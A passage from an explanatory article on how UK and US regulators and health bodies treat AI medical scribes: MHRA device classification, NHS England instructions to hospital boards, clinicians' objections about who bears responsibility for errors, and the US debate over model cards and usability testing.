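The MHRA bases this distinction mainly on what the manufacturer intends the product to do, including what it claims in advertising. If two scribes work identically but only one vendor claims that its product guides diagnosis, only that product is a medical device. The MHRA also describes warnings as "the lowest level of risk reduction" and tells manufacturers to reduce risks through design first. Asking a doctor to check a draft is often not a much stronger safeguard than a warning, but the guidance doesn't cover how to make a scribe safe if it isn't a medical device.

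That leaves much of the work to hospitals and their staff. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter sent to health service leaders on the same day, states that users remain responsible for reviewing and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. It also instructs boards to consider automation bias, train staff, monitor risks and secure the right to audit vendors, including when vendors update their models. These instructions go beyond checking the notes and give boards some responsibility, but they don't include measuring how many errors clinicians catch.

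The Royal College of Physicians objected that responsibility for errors would fall more heavily on clinicians and hospital trusts. It argued that a scribe selects what to include when it summarises a consultation, so it can influence diagnosis and treatment even if its vendor calls it an administrative tool. This is a fair point, because a doctor who later reads the note won't see a symptom the scribe left out.

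The college also said that the guidance departed from an earlier NHS rule, which required suppliers on the NHS's list of scribes to register their products as Class I medical devices. The change may matter less than it sounds, because only devices in Class IIa or above need certification by an outside body. A month later, when Healthwatch England published its warning about errors patients had found, Stanciuc reported that 27 scribes were in use in England with no national oversight.

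In a May 2026 HealthDay article, Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital group MedStar Health, said that the United States had no federal safeguard to vet scribe software. The federal office that regulates electronic health records had proposed relaxing its rules further by dropping requirements for developers to test record systems on doctors and nurses, and for "model cards" that explain how AI tools work. Officials said that few people had used the cards and that fewer rules would encourage competition. The American Hospital Association replied that hospitals need the information in the cards to use AI tools safely.

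Leigh Burchell, an executive at a company that makes health record systems, read the proposal differently. She thought developers would still have to test their products on users but would no longer have to report the results to the government. If she is right, hospitals that want to know how often clinicians made mistakes in those tests would have to ask the developers.
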